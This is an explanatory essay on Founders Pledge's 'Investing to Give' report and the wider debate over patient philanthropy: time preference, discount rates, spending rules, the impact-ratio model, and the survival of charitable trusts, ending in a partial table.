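# Founders Pledge's "Investing to Give" and the case for patient philanthropy

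## Why might a donor do more good by investing first?

Founders Pledge's *Investing to give* is a 2020 research report on the timing of charitable giving. Sjir Hoeijmakers, then a senior researcher at Founders Pledge, wrote it for the charity's members, who are entrepreneurs seeking advice on where, how and when to give. He concluded that investing money now to give it away later is a very promising strategy for individual donors who care about the long-term future, but he was not confident enough to claim that it does more good than giving today.

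A donor with $1 million can give it this year to the best charity she can find, or she can put it in something like a stock index fund and give away whatever it is then worth at a later date. Hoeijmakers calls the second option investing to give. The later date might be ten years away or far beyond her own lifetime, as it was for Benjamin Franklin, who left money to Boston and Philadelphia for two hundred years. Patient philanthropy is giving that counts benefits equally whenever they occur, so a patient donor has no objection to the wait as such.

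Investing before giving is less odd than it sounds. In *When should an effective altruist donate*, the philosopher William MacAskill pointed out that most people would find it strange to tell Harvard or Stanford to spend their endowments over the next few decades, yet a university that keeps its endowment is in effect assuming that it will spend the money at least as well later as now. He also noted that people balk at borrowing to give more today, though strong arguments for giving now may well be arguments for taking out a loan, at least while interest rates are low.

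### Why growth alone does not settle it

The obvious attraction of waiting is compound interest. Philip Trammell, an economist at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, worked out most of the theory of patient philanthropy. He says in *Phil Trammell on how becoming a 'patient philanthropist' might allow you to…* (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020) that the US stock market has returned more than 7% a year after inflation over the past century. At that rate, money doubles about every decade and grows roughly a thousandfold in a hundred years.

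The economist Robin Hanson had made similar arguments for years. In *Parable of the Multiplier Hole*, he imagined a hole in space through which people could toss gifts to another Earth, with each gift multiplying a millionfold on the way. He asked why so few people use compound interest to do the same for their distant descendants. A passage by Hanson in *A Rational Altruist Punch in The Stomach* calculates that 2% annual growth over 12,000 years multiplies a gift by a googol (a 1 followed by a hundred zeros), even after allowing for a 999 in 1,000 chance that nobody receives it. He argued more soberly in *If More Now, Less Later* that if people in the future will need help as much as people do now, and interest rates are positive, a donor who saves first can give more real help.

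A positive interest rate guarantees more dollars, but not that those dollars will do more good. If the cost of doing the same amount of good rises 5% a year, a fund growing at 5% can do no more good later than it can now, and one growing at 3% can do less. Costs can rise because people get richer, so another $100 makes less difference to them, or because other donors have already funded the cheapest ways of helping.

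A donor who waits also gives up the growth her gift could have produced. People who receive help now may use it productively, and the benefits spread. Christiano (2013), in *Giving now vs. later*, argued that these benefits end up growing only about as fast as the economy as a whole, since they eventually spread to everything people do. A year's delay therefore gains one year of market returns and loses one year of economic growth. On his account, a donor should give now only if the multiplier on her giving is falling at a rate greater than the gap between market returns and economic growth. He also expected that gap to close in the very long run, though not soon.

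None of this explains why there should be a gap in the first place, or why a donor should expect it to last.

### Other people's impatience

Trammell argues that a donor might do more good by investing first because most people are impatient, and their impatience pushes up the return on investments. His argument relies on pure time preference, which means valuing a benefit less only because it comes later. For example, a person has pure time preference if they would rather have a pleasant evening this week than an equally pleasant one next year, even when they are certain that either would happen.

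Trammell (2018), in *RPTP Is a Strong Reason to Consider Giving Later* (RPTP is the rate of pure time preference), considers people who accept a 7% return. At the margin, they are indifferent between spending a dollar today and having $1.07 next year. If they were perfectly patient, this would mean that a unit of welfare costs 7% more next year, presumably because they expect to be richer by then. But if they also discount next year's welfare by 2% merely because it comes later, the cost rises by only about 5%. A donor with no pure time preference who invests at 7% can therefore buy about 2% more welfare by waiting a year.

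After one year, the donor's $1,000 becomes $1,070, and the good she could have done for $1,000 now costs $1,050, so she can do about 1.9% more of it. After ten years she has $1,967 against a cost of $1,629, and can do 21% more good. After a century she has about $868,000 against a cost of about $131,500, and can do 6.6 times as much good as she could have done at the start. Her money grows 868-fold, but nearly all of that growth goes to keeping up with rising costs. The gain depends on a gap of two percentage points between the investment return and the growth in costs, and a fairly small mistake about either rate would eliminate it.

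Economists describe the same relationship with the Ramsey equation, which the economist Eva Vivalt used in *Give Later* to make her own case for waiting. It sets the return on investment equal to η times the growth rate, plus pure time preference. Here η (eta) measures how fast extra money loses value as people get richer. An extra dollar does half as much for someone twice as rich if η is 1, and a quarter as much if η is 2. With growth of 2.5% and η = 2, the cost of improving welfare rises 5% a year, as in Trammell's example. Vivalt compared a return of about 7% directly with growth of 3–4%, which is right only if η is 1. If η is 2 and growth is 3.5%, costs also rise 7% a year and a patient donor gains nothing by waiting. So the size of the gap between returns and rising costs is much less certain than the long record of stock market returns suggests.

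Trammell accepted that some costs might rise faster than the return for a while. The poorest people in the world may be catching up so quickly that the cost of helping them rises by more than 7% a year, in which case a donor who wants to help them should not wait until next year. He argued that this cannot go on indefinitely, because a donor can always give money to ordinary investors to spend on themselves, and the cost of doing good that way rises by only 5% a year. If the cost of every better option kept rising faster than that, giving to investors would eventually become the best option, and from then on the cost of doing good could rise no faster than 5% a year.

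He quantified this in the interview with Wiblin and colleagues by supposing that global poverty disappears and only typical investors in rich countries are left to help. After 279 years of 2% growth, they would be about 250 times richer than today, while a fund earning 4.4% would have grown about 165,000-fold. By his calculation, giving them the fund then would create more welfare than giving the original sum to the world's poorest now. He did not think anyone should do this. The calculation is a lower bound, and it holds only on a utilitarian view that gives no extra weight to the badly off, and only if money continues to improve lives at levels of wealth nobody has experienced.

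### Where the argument can fail

The gain from waiting depends on using the donor's time preference rather than the recipient's. A recipient as impatient as the investors in Trammell's example would be just as happy with $1 now as with $1.07 next year, so a donor who wants to give people what they would choose themselves gains nothing by waiting. *Two arguments against patient philanthropy* bases an objection on the fact that people who receive cash now could invest it themselves. According to Vivalt, economists tend to respect people's time preferences, while effective altruists (members of a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good) mostly do not. Economists also disagree widely about the right rate of time preference, and she cites 0.1% a year from the Stern report on climate change and 3% from the economist William Nordhaus. In Trammell's example, a donor who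 used 0.1% would still gain 1.8% a year by waiting, while one who used 3% would lose about 1% a year.

How much this matters probably depends on how long the donor waits. Over ten or twenty years, the patient donor is overruling living people about their own lives, which needs some justification. Over two centuries, the people who lose by the wait are not the ones who benefit from it. Trammell thinks that how people discount their descendants relative to themselves may matter even more than how they discount their own later years, and it is hard to see why a donor should defer to someone who gives little weight to the interests of people not yet born.

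The extra return may also have nothing to do with impatience. Investors want to be paid for risk as well as for waiting. If the extra two points in the example are payment for risk, then a safe investment returns 5%, costs rise at 5%, and the gap disappears. The donor can still earn 7% on average by holding shares, but she will tend to have the least money after a crash, when people are poorer and each dollar would do the most good. Trammell said that if his argument fails, the most likely reason is that people have no pure time preference. A reader had asked him why financial advisers question clients about risk tolerance but never about time preference. He replied that advisers do ask how much a client wants to have by the age of 65, and that impatience shapes the answer. He also knew of work by the economists Gabaix and Laibson that attributes apparent discounting to uncertainty about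 future payoffs. But he cited a study by Clark and colleagues in which impatience explained more of the variation in retirement saving than risk tolerance did, and on balance he thought pure impatience was real.

Trammell may be right about that, but his figures could still be too generous. In the interview he set risk aside and assumed a single low-risk rate of return, yet the 7% he quoted is the historical return of the US stock market, and shares are not a low-risk investment. He also mentioned that a hundred-year lease costs about 90% as much as owning the land outright, so a patient buyer can get everything after the first century for a tenth of the full price. This shows how cheaply the distant future sells, but not how much of the discount comes from impatience and how much from risk or expected growth.

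Founders Pledge used the argument from pure time preference only as support, and Hoeijmakers's numerical estimates do not depend on it. He described the argument as separate and theoretical, and noted that academics substantially disagree about the extent of pure time preference, though most economists seem to accept that there is some.

### How much to spend each year

If waiting one more year always does more good, a donor should apparently wait for ever and never give. Trammell answered that the chance to invest at such a favourable rate must end at some point. Someone may be about to seize the money, or the world may become so rich that it runs short of projects worth investing in. If the end of the world were the only limit, he wrote, the best plan would be "one massive act of charity on the last day". Hanson, in *Let Us Give To Future*, expected large charitable funds to end the opportunity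 sooner by lowering interest rates as their savings became a big part of the world economy.

In practice a donor has reasons to spend something every year. She may not have the money next year, and the first dollars she spends in any year do more good than the last.

The philanthropic discount rate, δ (delta), is the yearly rate at which a donor marks down future giving. For a patient donor, it includes no pure time preference. It consists mainly of three yearly risks, which Trammell adds together: that the money becomes useless, most obviously because humanity has died out; that it is expropriated (lost through seizure, taxation, theft or legal change); and that the aims of whoever controls it change over time, which is called value drift. Some writers also raise δ if they expect the best opportunities to disappear and lower it if they expect donors to learn how to find better ones.

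With δ in hand, and on the assumption that the donor is the only funder of her cause, there is a formula for the share of the fund to spend each year:

share spent = (rη − r + δ) / η

Here r is the fund's return, and η now measures how fast extra charitable spending loses value. *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* credits the underlying result to the mathematician Frank Ramsey, who published it in 1928, and this version to Trammell.

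| Discount rate δ | Share spent if η = 1 | Share spent if η = 2 and r = 5% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 2.75% |
| 2% | 2% | 3.5% |

When η is 1, the share equals δ whatever the return. A higher return is a reason to save more, but it also makes the future fund richer, so each dollar saved for later does less good. At η = 1 these two effects cancel exactly. At η = 2 the good done by each extra dollar falls faster as spending rises, so the donor should spend more now. For example, with δ at 0.5%, a return of 5% and η = 1, a $1 million fund pays out about $5,000 in the first year and about $450,000 a year after a century of growth. At η = 2 it starts at $27,500 and reaches about $260,000.

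People debating patient philanthropy spend a lot of effort on the discount rate, δ, understandably, because it includes all the dramatic risks. The table suggests that η deserves about as much. Quadrupling δ from 0.5% to 2% raises annual spending by only about a quarter if η is 2, while moving η from 1 to 2 raises annual spending more than fivefold if δ is 0.5%.

Trammell applied the η = 1 version to the effective altruism movement's giving in his interview with Wiblin and colleagues. By a rough calculation, the movement was giving away about 5% of its assets each year, counting the present value of income that members had pledged to donate. That would be the right rate if the discount rate were 5%, which he thought rather high, though he saw some force in the arguments that the present is an unusually important time.

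### When other donors are less patient

Few donors are the only funder of anything. Trammell's most striking results concern several funders who differ in patience but pay for the same public good, something they all value and none can keep for themselves, such as the control of a disease.

Suppose a large foundation discounts the future at 3% a year and a small one at 1%. The large foundation sets its spending so that, after discounting next year's benefits by 3%, it values a dollar spent now and a dollar invested and spent next year equally. The small foundation discounts those benefits by only 1%, so from its point of view the invested dollar does about 2% more good. This is the same as the interest rate argument, with an impatient foundation in place of the impatient investor. The small foundation does best to keep its money invested, and since the same reasoning applies each year, the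 advantage compounds to about sevenfold over a century.

The case for investing first lasts until the small foundation has grown enough for its own spending to make a noticeable difference to the total. Very small funds take longest to reach that point, so patience is worth most to them. In the simplest versions of the model in Trammell (2021), *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, the patient funder spends nothing early on and the impatient funder spends nothing later. As the patient funder's share of the initial budget falls towards zero, the ratio of what it achieves by acting patiently to what it would achieve by acting on a higher discount rate typically grows without limit. A patient funder with a tiny share would therefore give up almost its whole budget to be able to wait.

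Impatient funders also benefit from this. They have what Trammell calls a first-mover advantage, because they can spend quickly knowing that someone else will fund the later years. An earlier paper, *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (Trammell 2020), examines how a patient funder could respond. It lets costs, returns and discount rates vary over time, and allows the patient funder to subsidise later spending by impatient funders. Trammell found that the patient funder often does best to invest everything until it is rich enough to pay for subsidies that bring about the spending schedule it wants. He concluded that, on standard assumptions, patient philanthropists should invest most of their resources in most circumstances, whether they aim to improve human welfare in the near term or to improve the long-term future.

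Under the spending formula, a sole funder with a low discount rate spends a little every year, while this advice has a small patient funder among impatient ones spend nothing. The two differ because the formula applies to a cause with one funder, or to funders who coordinate as if they were one. Trammell's rule of thumb was for patient philanthropists as a whole, so a single small donor can save every dollar and still be consistent with it, provided that others are already spending at least as much as the formula requires.

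The 2021 model is deliberately simple. Each funder has a fixed total to give and chooses only when to give it, so funders can't inspire others to give more, and no new donors appear. The model also includes only one public good. In reality, a patient donor may think that impatient donors are funding the wrong things, and the good she wants to fund may have hardly any money now, which removes most of her reason to wait. Each funder's discount rate is also constant. A donor who believes that this century is far more dangerous than later ones would start with a high rate and lower it over time, and would spend more early on.

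Without such complications, the waits can be very long. Using parameter values he considered plausible, Trammell raised the possibility, which he called extreme, that patient donors who care equally about everyone in the world should, at least in some circumstances, invest for centuries and give nothing away until they own a substantial share of the world's wealth.

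## How did the report compare giving now with giving in ten years?

Hoeijmakers built the comparison around Mary, a fictional Founders Pledge member who has $1 million and cares about people regardless of where or when they live. She wants the highest expected impact on the long-term future, so she will accept a high chance of failure if success would do enough good. Founders Pledge would pick the best opportunity it could find for her, whether she gives today or puts the money into a fund that invests it and gives it away later.

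Founders Pledge simplified Mary's choice in three ways. The fund pays out after exactly ten years, it holds only stock index funds, and Mary cannot choose investment-like giving, meaning donations that mainly make more money or people available for the best opportunities later. The last simplification matters most, because investment-like giving is probably the strongest alternative to investing.

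The impact ratio is the good Mary can expect to do by waiting ten years, divided by the good she would do with the same sum today:

impact ratio = financial returns × persistence × difference in cost-effectiveness

For example, suppose her money doubles, she has a 10% chance of losing it, and the best opportunity in ten years does 50% more good per dollar. The ratio is then 2 × 0.9 × 1.5 = 2.7. Hoeijmakers gave each factor a range of values, based mostly on historical data and expert surveys. He combined the ranges in Guesstimate, a tool that runs a calculation thousands of times with randomly drawn inputs.

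### Returns and persistence

An investor in the US stock market could typically double her money in a decade, before inflation. If prices rise 2% a year, the doubled sum buys only about 1.64 times as much as the original. Hoeijmakers's *The case for investing to give later* (2020) set out an early version of the model a few months before the report. It put the return on index funds at 5% a year after inflation, which gives almost the same answer. He took that figure from global returns since 1900 because the American market did unusually well, while some others, such as the Rio de Janeiro stock exchange, no longer exist. A reader who invests professionally thought 5% was still too high. Safe interest rates had fallen by about three percentage points, so he would have cut the estimate to 2%, at which Mary's money grows by only 22% in ten years.

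Persistence had the least influence on the result. The main risks are losing the money and value drift. Founders Pledge thought good legal design could prevent most of both, for instance by requiring the fund to give to charity and by separating it legally from Founders Pledge itself. A duty to give to charity would stop people from spending the money on themselves, but not from giving it to a mediocre charity.

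In the earlier post, Hoeijmakers guessed that a strongly committed donor faces value drift of 2% a year, while the sources he cited suggested about 10% for individual members of the effective altruism movement. After ten years, about 82% of the money would still serve its original purpose at the 2% rate, but only 35% would at 10%, a loss that would more than cancel a doubling in the market. So persistence is a minor factor only if the legal design works, and even then only because ten years is a short time.

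### What will donors know in ten years?

The best giving opportunity in ten years could be worse than today's, because other donors may already have funded the most cost-effective work. It could also be better, mainly because of exogenous learning, which is knowledge about better ways to give that people gain whether or not Mary gives now. This includes scientific advances, moral progress, and the results of other people's experiments with new kinds of charity. It also includes Founders Pledge's own research over the decade, since that doesn't depend on Mary's donation. Endogenous learning is knowledge that her own giving produces, such as the results of a study she funds.

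Most of the experts Founders Pledge surveyed thought exogenous learning would do more than anything else to raise the cost-effectiveness of giving over ten years, and that it would very probably outweigh the effect of more donors competing for the same opportunities. Many saw a meaningful chance that it would make giving more than ten times as cost-effective. Some disagreed, and Founders Pledge acknowledged important limitations in the survey's method and sample. It also thought there was a somewhat plausible case that the best opportunities would get worse.

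A tenfold gain is more plausible because the field was very young. In 2020 Hoeijmakers guessed that fewer than 200 people worked full time on how best to improve the long-term future, and he dated the first institutional research into what to fund for that purpose to about 2014. Charities can also differ enormously in how much good they do per dollar. MacAskill compared the roughly $3,500 it cost to save a life by distributing bednets with the about $7 million that the US government spends to save one more life at home. A donor who knew only about American programmes could therefore do 2,000 times as much good by learning about bednets, whereas thirty years of 7% returns would multiply her money less than eightfold.

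That example probably overstates how much Mary could gain. The gain comes from considering poor countries for the first time, and Mary already has advisers who compare causes across the world. She could still make a discovery of that size, perhaps about which problems matter most, but she has already made the easiest one.

### Why the average is so much higher than the typical result

Founders Pledge estimated a 70% chance that Mary does more good by investing. The mean impact ratio was nine, and the 90% credible interval (the range that should contain the true value with 90% probability) ran from 0.1 to almost 40. It made the same comparison for donors who want to help people alive today and for those who want to reduce animal suffering in the near term:

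| Donor's aim | Chance that investing wins | Mean impact ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Long-term future | 70% | 9 |
| People alive today | 50% | 2.1 |
| Animals | 60% | 4.2 |

A small chance of a very large ratio can produce a mean of nine, so the mean doesn't imply that Mary should expect to do about nine times as much good. In a made-up example, the ratio has a 30% chance of being 0.3, a 50% chance of being 2 and a 20% chance of being 40. Investing does better 70% of the time and the mean is about 9.1, but the most likely ratio is 2. Replacing the 40 with a 2 lowers the mean to about 1.5, though investing still does better 70% of the time.

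The published figures fit this pattern. If the ratio follows a lognormal distribution (a bell curve for quantities that grow by multiplication), an interval from 0.1 to 40 implies a median of 2, a mean of about 10 and a 65% chance that investing does better than giving now. The median is roughly what stock market returns alone would produce, and about half of the mean comes from the best 5% of outcomes. Founders Pledge similarly attributed investing's usual advantage to financial returns and the high mean to the difference in cost-effectiveness. The headline figure therefore depends on a less-than-even chance of very large gains from exogenous learning.

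Mary wants to do the most good in expectation, so she doesn't object to relying on a minority chance. But relying on it gives the least certain part of the model the most influence on the result. Hoeijmakers had already encountered this problem in the earlier version, where investing for one year multiplied Mary's impact by about 1.01 on average, but the average for ten years ranged from 13 to 13,000 depending on which random numbers the software drew.

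Compounding produces this gap. Suppose Mary's impact is equally likely to grow by 30% every year or to shrink by 30% every year. On average she gains nothing in the first year. After ten years she has either 13.8 times her original impact or almost none of it, an average of about 6.9. Hoeijmakers regarded this as a real reason to invest when rates are uncertain, and the arithmetic is right if a good rate lasts all ten years. But several readers thought the model made lasting good rates too likely. One pointed out that it drew investment returns and diminishing returns separately, so its average depended heavily on cases in which the movement became vastly richer and still had excellent things to fund. For the final report, Founders Pledge considered correlations between the factors and found them too weak to change the overall balance. Its mean of nine is at least lower than the mean from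 any of those early runs.

Averaging ratios can also exaggerate the value of learning. Suppose Mary must choose between two charities, one of which does 10 units of good and the other 1, and she can't yet tell which is which. If she gives now, she can expect to do 5.5 units. If she waits until someone finds out, she does 10, which is 1.8 times as much. But averaging the ratios gives 5.5, because half the time she would have picked the better charity anyway, for a ratio of 1, and half the time the worse one, for a ratio of 10. How much this inflates the figure of nine depends on what the experts meant by a tenfold improvement. They may have been imagining charities ten times better than today's best ones are expected to be, or the discovery that some of today's favourites do very little.

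Founders Pledge thought exogenous learning probably also explained the lower figures for people alive today. Research on helping them is easier to do well, has had far more time and money, and can draw on decades of development economics. In his earlier post, Hoeijmakers noted that GiveWell, which evaluates global health and poverty charities, put the cost of saving a life with bednets at $2,300 in both 2012 and 2019. A 50% chance that investing does more good than giving now puts the median ratio at about 1, so in the median case falling cost-effectiveness and losses cancel out the market gains. The figures for animals are more favorable to investing, but Founders Pledge expected plenty of investment-like giving to be available there, which strengthens the case for giving now.

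### Why not pay for the learning now?

When the report came out, a reader suggested to Hoeijmakers that if new knowledge could be so valuable, Mary could spend her $1 million on producing it sooner. He agreed that there was a strong case for funding research into which problems deserve the most resources, but gave three reasons why investing might still be better. First, some insights depend on earlier ones, so the research has to happen in a certain order. Second, other people may pay for the research if Mary does not, and their money might otherwise go to something less useful. Third, funders can't quickly expand the research, because good researchers take years to train and the few existing institutes can absorb only so much money.

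These are good reasons not to spend the whole $1 million on research this year, but weaker reasons to spend nothing. If researchers take ten years to train, a donor who wants them in ten years has to start paying for their training now. The need to do research in order also favours an early start, because delaying the first step delays the rest.

Mary can treat learning as exogenous only if someone else funds it. One reader of the earlier post worried that the calculation just worked out how much free riding a donor could get away with. Another replied that an investor who offsets other donors' impatience doesn't reduce their impact. The reply seems right for one donor among many, but it stops being true if enough donors follow the same advice.

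Donors also learn by giving. Michael Aird, a researcher who had commented on a draft, argued in a discussion of the Founders Pledge report that it focused on what humanity knows and overlooked what a particular donor knows. A donor who is already funding a field has to keep up with it, gets access to its experts and finds out what she is good at. Aird offered these as quick, low-confidence thoughts, but they support giving a nontrivial amount early. *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, a 2026 post by the charitable funding platform Manifund, adds that new organisations need time to work out what to do and donors need time to evaluate their early grants. Small grants would probably provide much of this experience, so Mary could give $50,000 a year and still keep most of her money invested.

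### Giving that works like an investment

The benefits of an ordinary donation may spread for years, but the donor can't redirect them. If Mary helps a farmer buy a better roof, the farmer decides what to do with the savings. If she instead persuades someone with similar values, who would otherwise give nothing, to invest for later giving, more money will be available for whatever turns out to be the best opportunity, just as if she had invested more herself. This kind of investment-like giving therefore benefits from exogenous learning as much as investing does, and Founders Pledge thought it could match or beat the compound returns of investing, even in the longer term.

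MacAskill's example was Giving What We Can, which he co-founded and which encourages people to pledge at least 10% of their income to highly effective charities. He reported that its lowest estimate was $6 raised for those charities per dollar spent, and that its best guess was $100 of value. A reader of Harris's *Summary* of the paper pointed out that the $100 figure came from a 2015 evaluation and that a newer estimate was $30. More recently, Giving What We Can expected to sustain a multiplier of at least five.

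Even a fivefold return is large, since an investment growing at 7% a year would take about 24 years to match it. It is fairer to compare this return with financial returns alone, which less than double Mary's money in ten years after inflation, than with the mean ratio of nine, because people who pledge a share of their income for life will also give on the basis of what researchers learn later. However, much of what pledgers give goes straight to charities that help people now, and only the part that is saved or spent on more fundraising keeps compounding. The next dollar may also achieve less than the average one, particularly if other donors fund the same opportunity.

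Aird leaned towards investing, but said he might be wrong, mainly because investment-like giving could be a strong option. Another reader leaned the other way, because many very able people had never thought about which problems to work on, and few organisations were competing to hire them. By 2026, according to Manifund, MacAskill himself thought that spending now in order to give more, and more effectively, later would often look better than either investing or ordinary giving. Manifund largely agreed, but doubted that this kind of spending differs much from ordinary giving, since a grant to a new charity does good now and also creates something to fund later. If so, a donor can't easily set investment-like giving aside as a special case, and Mary's result is much less useful as practical advice.

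### Keeping the choice open

The model also understates the case for investing in one respect, because it assumes Mary gives after exactly ten years. A real donor who invests can give at any later date, whether after three years or thirty, and she would lose all those options by giving now. So a ten-year ratio below 1 would not have shown that Mary should give immediately, since some other date might still be better. Waiting also gives her time to learn more about when to give.

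A flexible donor can hold her money until an unusually good opportunity appears. MacAskill showed that this can do more good than giving at once, even while opportunities are getting worse on average. In his example, the best opportunity today does 1 unit of good. Each year there is a 10% chance that a new one appears that does 2 units, and otherwise the best available gets 20% worse. After seven years there is a 52% chance that the better opportunity has appeared, so a donor who waits for it can expect to do 0.52 × 2 = 1.04 units of good, slightly more than by giving at once. The expected good increases with the time she is prepared to wait.

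The example leaves out investment growth and the risk of losing the money. With a 2% yearly chance of loss or value drift, a donor who waits as long as necessary can expect about 1.66 units. With a 10% chance, she can expect only about 0.95 and would do better to give now, though investment growth of 5% a year would raise this to about 1.26. She must also be willing to spend when the opportunity arises, and it must still need her money, which is less likely if other donors are holding reserves for the same purpose. Founders Pledge thought a fund of limited size could capture most of the value of this strategy.

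### What Founders Pledge recommended

Founders Pledge was not confident that investing does more good than giving now, so it advised members who care about the long-term future only to consider making investing part of their philanthropy. It regarded investment-like giving as a good alternative. It thought investing was less promising for members who want to help people alive today, and worth considering only once a suitable fund existed. It was less sure of its conclusions about animals. Founders Pledge also saw a strong argument for setting up its own long-term investment fund.

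The advice applies to individual donors and becomes less reliable for budgets above about $100 million. A donor that large noticeably changes the funding available for the best opportunities in a given year, so each extra dollar she spends that year does less good. Founders Pledge also did not expect the advice to hold indefinitely. It would be time to start giving if exogenous learning slowed permanently or expected investment returns fell substantially, and an extraordinary opportunity could justify spending part of the money at any time.

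## Do rising costs, failed trusts and legal limits undo the gain from waiting?

A donor gains by waiting only if her fund grows faster than the cost of doing good and the money is still there when she wants to spend it. The forum post *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* compares the two growth rates for a donor who gives cash to the world's poorest people. After inflation, the income at the top of the poorest tenth of humanity grew 2.62% a year over the last 35 years, while shares around the world returned about 5.2% a year over the last 125.

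The post first assumes that η is 1, so a dollar does half as much good for someone twice as rich. The cost of doing the same good then rises 2.62% a year, and the donor can do about 2.5% more good for each year she waits, or 28% more over a decade. A reader doubted the assumption because going from £1,000 a year to £2,000 seemed to matter far more than going from £20,000 to £40,000. The author had taken it from Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, but later noticed that GiveWell sometimes uses η = 1.59. For a small gift, that value raises the growth in costs to about 4.2% a year and cuts the gain from waiting to about 1% a year. A 1% yearly risk of losing the money removes nearly all of that gain. If η is 2, waiting does slightly less good than giving now, even with no risk of losing the money.

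When η is above 1, there is a limit to how much good any sum can do for one person, and richer people are closer to it. A donor who waits too long therefore ends up with a huge fund and recipients who hardly need it. On the post's figures, with η at 1.59 and recipients spending the gift within a year, the best time to give is when the gift would raise their income for that year by a little under 90%. A fund that could raise its chosen recipients' incomes by only 1% today would take about 180 years to reach that point.

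Most donors who want to help the poor can find something more effective than giving cash, but those opportunities may not last. If other donors fully fund the best health programmes within five years, a donor who waits will miss them. The author replied that the options had so far improved. In 2015 GiveWell listed three charities that it thought were 5–10 times as effective as cash, and in 2018 it listed seven that it thought were 5–15 times as effective. Michael Dickens's *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* found a similar trend in GiveWell's figures for its most cost-effective charity, but warned against taking such estimates literally. A few years of improvement are also weak evidence about what will happen over a century. As global health improves, the advantage of health programmes over cash will probably shrink.

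### Would the poor rather have the money now?

In December 2025, Yarrow Bouchard argued more directly against waiting in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*. The first argument concerns a donor with $10 billion who could give it to poor people as cash through the charity GiveDirectly. If the recipients put it in an index fund at 7% a year, they would have $8.68 trillion in 2126. A foundation that invested the money for them would have the same amount, so it would add nothing. Bouchard thinks spending the cash on food or medicine would probably benefit them more than investing it. Presumably, few poor people would want a foundation to take half their income and invest it for twenty years.

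Trammell replied that donors should do what is best for recipients and their descendants, which means being more patient than the recipients are. To accept this, a donor has to believe that a family who spends the cash today gives its descendants too little weight. That is easier to believe about a comfortable investor than about a family that can't afford medicine.

Bouchard's second argument compares how many lives the money could save now and in a hundred years. At GiveWell's upper estimate of $5,500 per life, $10 billion saves about 1.82 million people today. Bouchard supposes that in a hundred years the poorest countries will be as rich as the United States is now, and that saving a life there will cost $7.5 million. At that cost, the $8.68 trillion would save about 1.16 million people, 36% fewer.

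This result depends on costs rising about 7.5% a year, just faster than the 7% return. If saving a life cost less than about $4.8 million in 2126, waiting would save more people. But Bouchard's 7% return is optimistic, which favors waiting. At a 5.2% return, the fund would reach about $1.6 trillion and save only 212,000 people.

Bouchard also tests a wait of exactly 100 years. Trammell pointed out that his own argument allows that giving now may beat waiting a century, that costs may rise faster than returns in some years, and that the yearly risk of expropriation may be significant. It implies only that giving at some later date would probably do more good than giving now. Suppose costs rise as Bouchard expects while poor countries catch up, and by 5% a year after that. A fund earning 7% would then make up the lost ground in about 24 years. With a 0.5% yearly risk of losing everything throughout,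 it would need about 70 years.

Bouchard answered that the numbers needed to settle such questions can't be known. In one forecasting exercise, a small change in wording changed people's estimates by a factor of about 750,000. Bouchard therefore prefers to stop, or at least slow down, when an argument needs a number that nobody can justify. That is a sensible warning about a 200-year projection, but it also applies to the $7.5 million cost of saving a life in 2126. If neither side may use such numbers, Bouchard can still rely on the common-sense view that helping people now is good, while the patient donor has few arguments left for waiting.

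### How long do charitable trusts last?

Franklin left Boston and Philadelphia £1,000 each in two-hundred-year bequests, for the cities to lend to young tradesmen. Both funds lasted the full two centuries, and by 1990 Boston had about $5 million and Philadelphia $2.3 million. Over 200 years, a difference in annual growth of only 0.4 percentage points is enough to produce that gap.

Other trusts have done much worse. The trustees of Wellington R. Burt's estate turned the equivalent of about $400 million into about $100 million over almost a century of American economic growth, even though there was no scandal or seizure. A reader of Hanson's 12,000-year calculation gave this example and thought the case for perpetual trusts was hopeless, citing an estimate that 99% of organisations die within a century, or about 4.5% a year. At that rate, the chance of lasting 12,000 years is 1 in 10^240,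 which is too small for even Hanson's googol-fold growth to offset.

The critic's main evidence was historical. Muslims founded a great many waqfs, or permanent charitable endowments, but few survive. The critic knew of no surviving endowment among the temples, hospitals and homes of the Greek and Roman world. In *Discounting for patient philanthropists*, Trammell objected that the founders may not have meant these institutions to be permanent, that many of the closures had a common cause, and that expropriation may not become more likely as a fund grows.

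The critic's answer about the founders' intentions was convincing. *The Waqf (Ḥubus)* (Trifiletti 2026) describes the waqf as an irrevocable and perpetual dedication of property to pious purposes. The record of waqfs is therefore good evidence about how long charities survive. But because a waqf gives away what its property earns, the record is not good evidence about how well charities would reinvest their income for centuries.

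Trammell was right about common causes, though. Suppose a conqueror who seizes every endowment in a region has a 0.5% chance of arriving each year. A single endowment then has a 0.7% chance of lasting a thousand years. A billion endowments in that region would share that 0.7% chance, and if they all failed, the odds of survival would look worse than one in a billion. If one conquest caused all the failures, they reveal little more about the yearly risk than one failure would, which the critic overlooked in replying that a billion failures are still a billion failures. For the same reason, the historical record can't show that the risk is low. Common causes also can't explain the endowments that managers or heirs ruined one at a time.

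The disagreement over whether size makes a fund safer is harder to settle. In the interview with Wiblin and colleagues, Trammell recalled that waqfs had come to own more than a tenth, and in places perhaps a fifth, of the economies of Egypt, Persia and the Ottoman Empire, and that they were eventually lost to expropriation or the First World War. The critic added that the Catholic Church had owned about a quarter of England before it lost its property there, in a country where property was otherwise unusually secure. Trammell replied that many small fortunes disappeared too, and that a large fund can spend more on protecting itself. He also imagined many patient donors with separate funds, which would be a less obvious target than one enormous foundation, though this would not protect them from a government that changed the law for all of them.

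### What the risks do to the gain

Trammell's own very tentative estimate of the combined risk of expropriation and value drift was 0.5% a year. He based it on what he called a cursory look at institutions of the past thousand years that had clear aims and intended to last, which tended to keep to those aims for about 200 years. He left out family trusts, which had done badly. Medieval religious orders often began with vows of poverty but had palaces two centuries later, and when reformers broke away, the original orders kept the money.

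Dickens used the same 0.5% for institutions, compared with about 10% a year for individual donors. He put the risk of nationwide expropriation at no more than 0.05% a year, because it had happened in only two of 23 major countries since 1900 (Russia and China). He put the yearly chance of human extinction at 0.001% to 0.2%. Using forecasts from 2020 or earlier, he put the yearly chance that superintelligent AI makes money useless, either by causing extinction or by making everyone rich, at 0.001% to 3%. His total for an institution was 0.5% to 2.3% a year, but the upper ends of his ranges add up to more than 3.5%, even if the AI figure already includes all the extinction risk.

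These rates can be set against the gain from waiting in the cash-transfer model. The table gives the change in expected good from waiting one more year, for a small gift:

| Yearly risk of losing the money's value | η = 1 | η = 1.59 | η = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | +2.5% | +1.0% | −0.1% |
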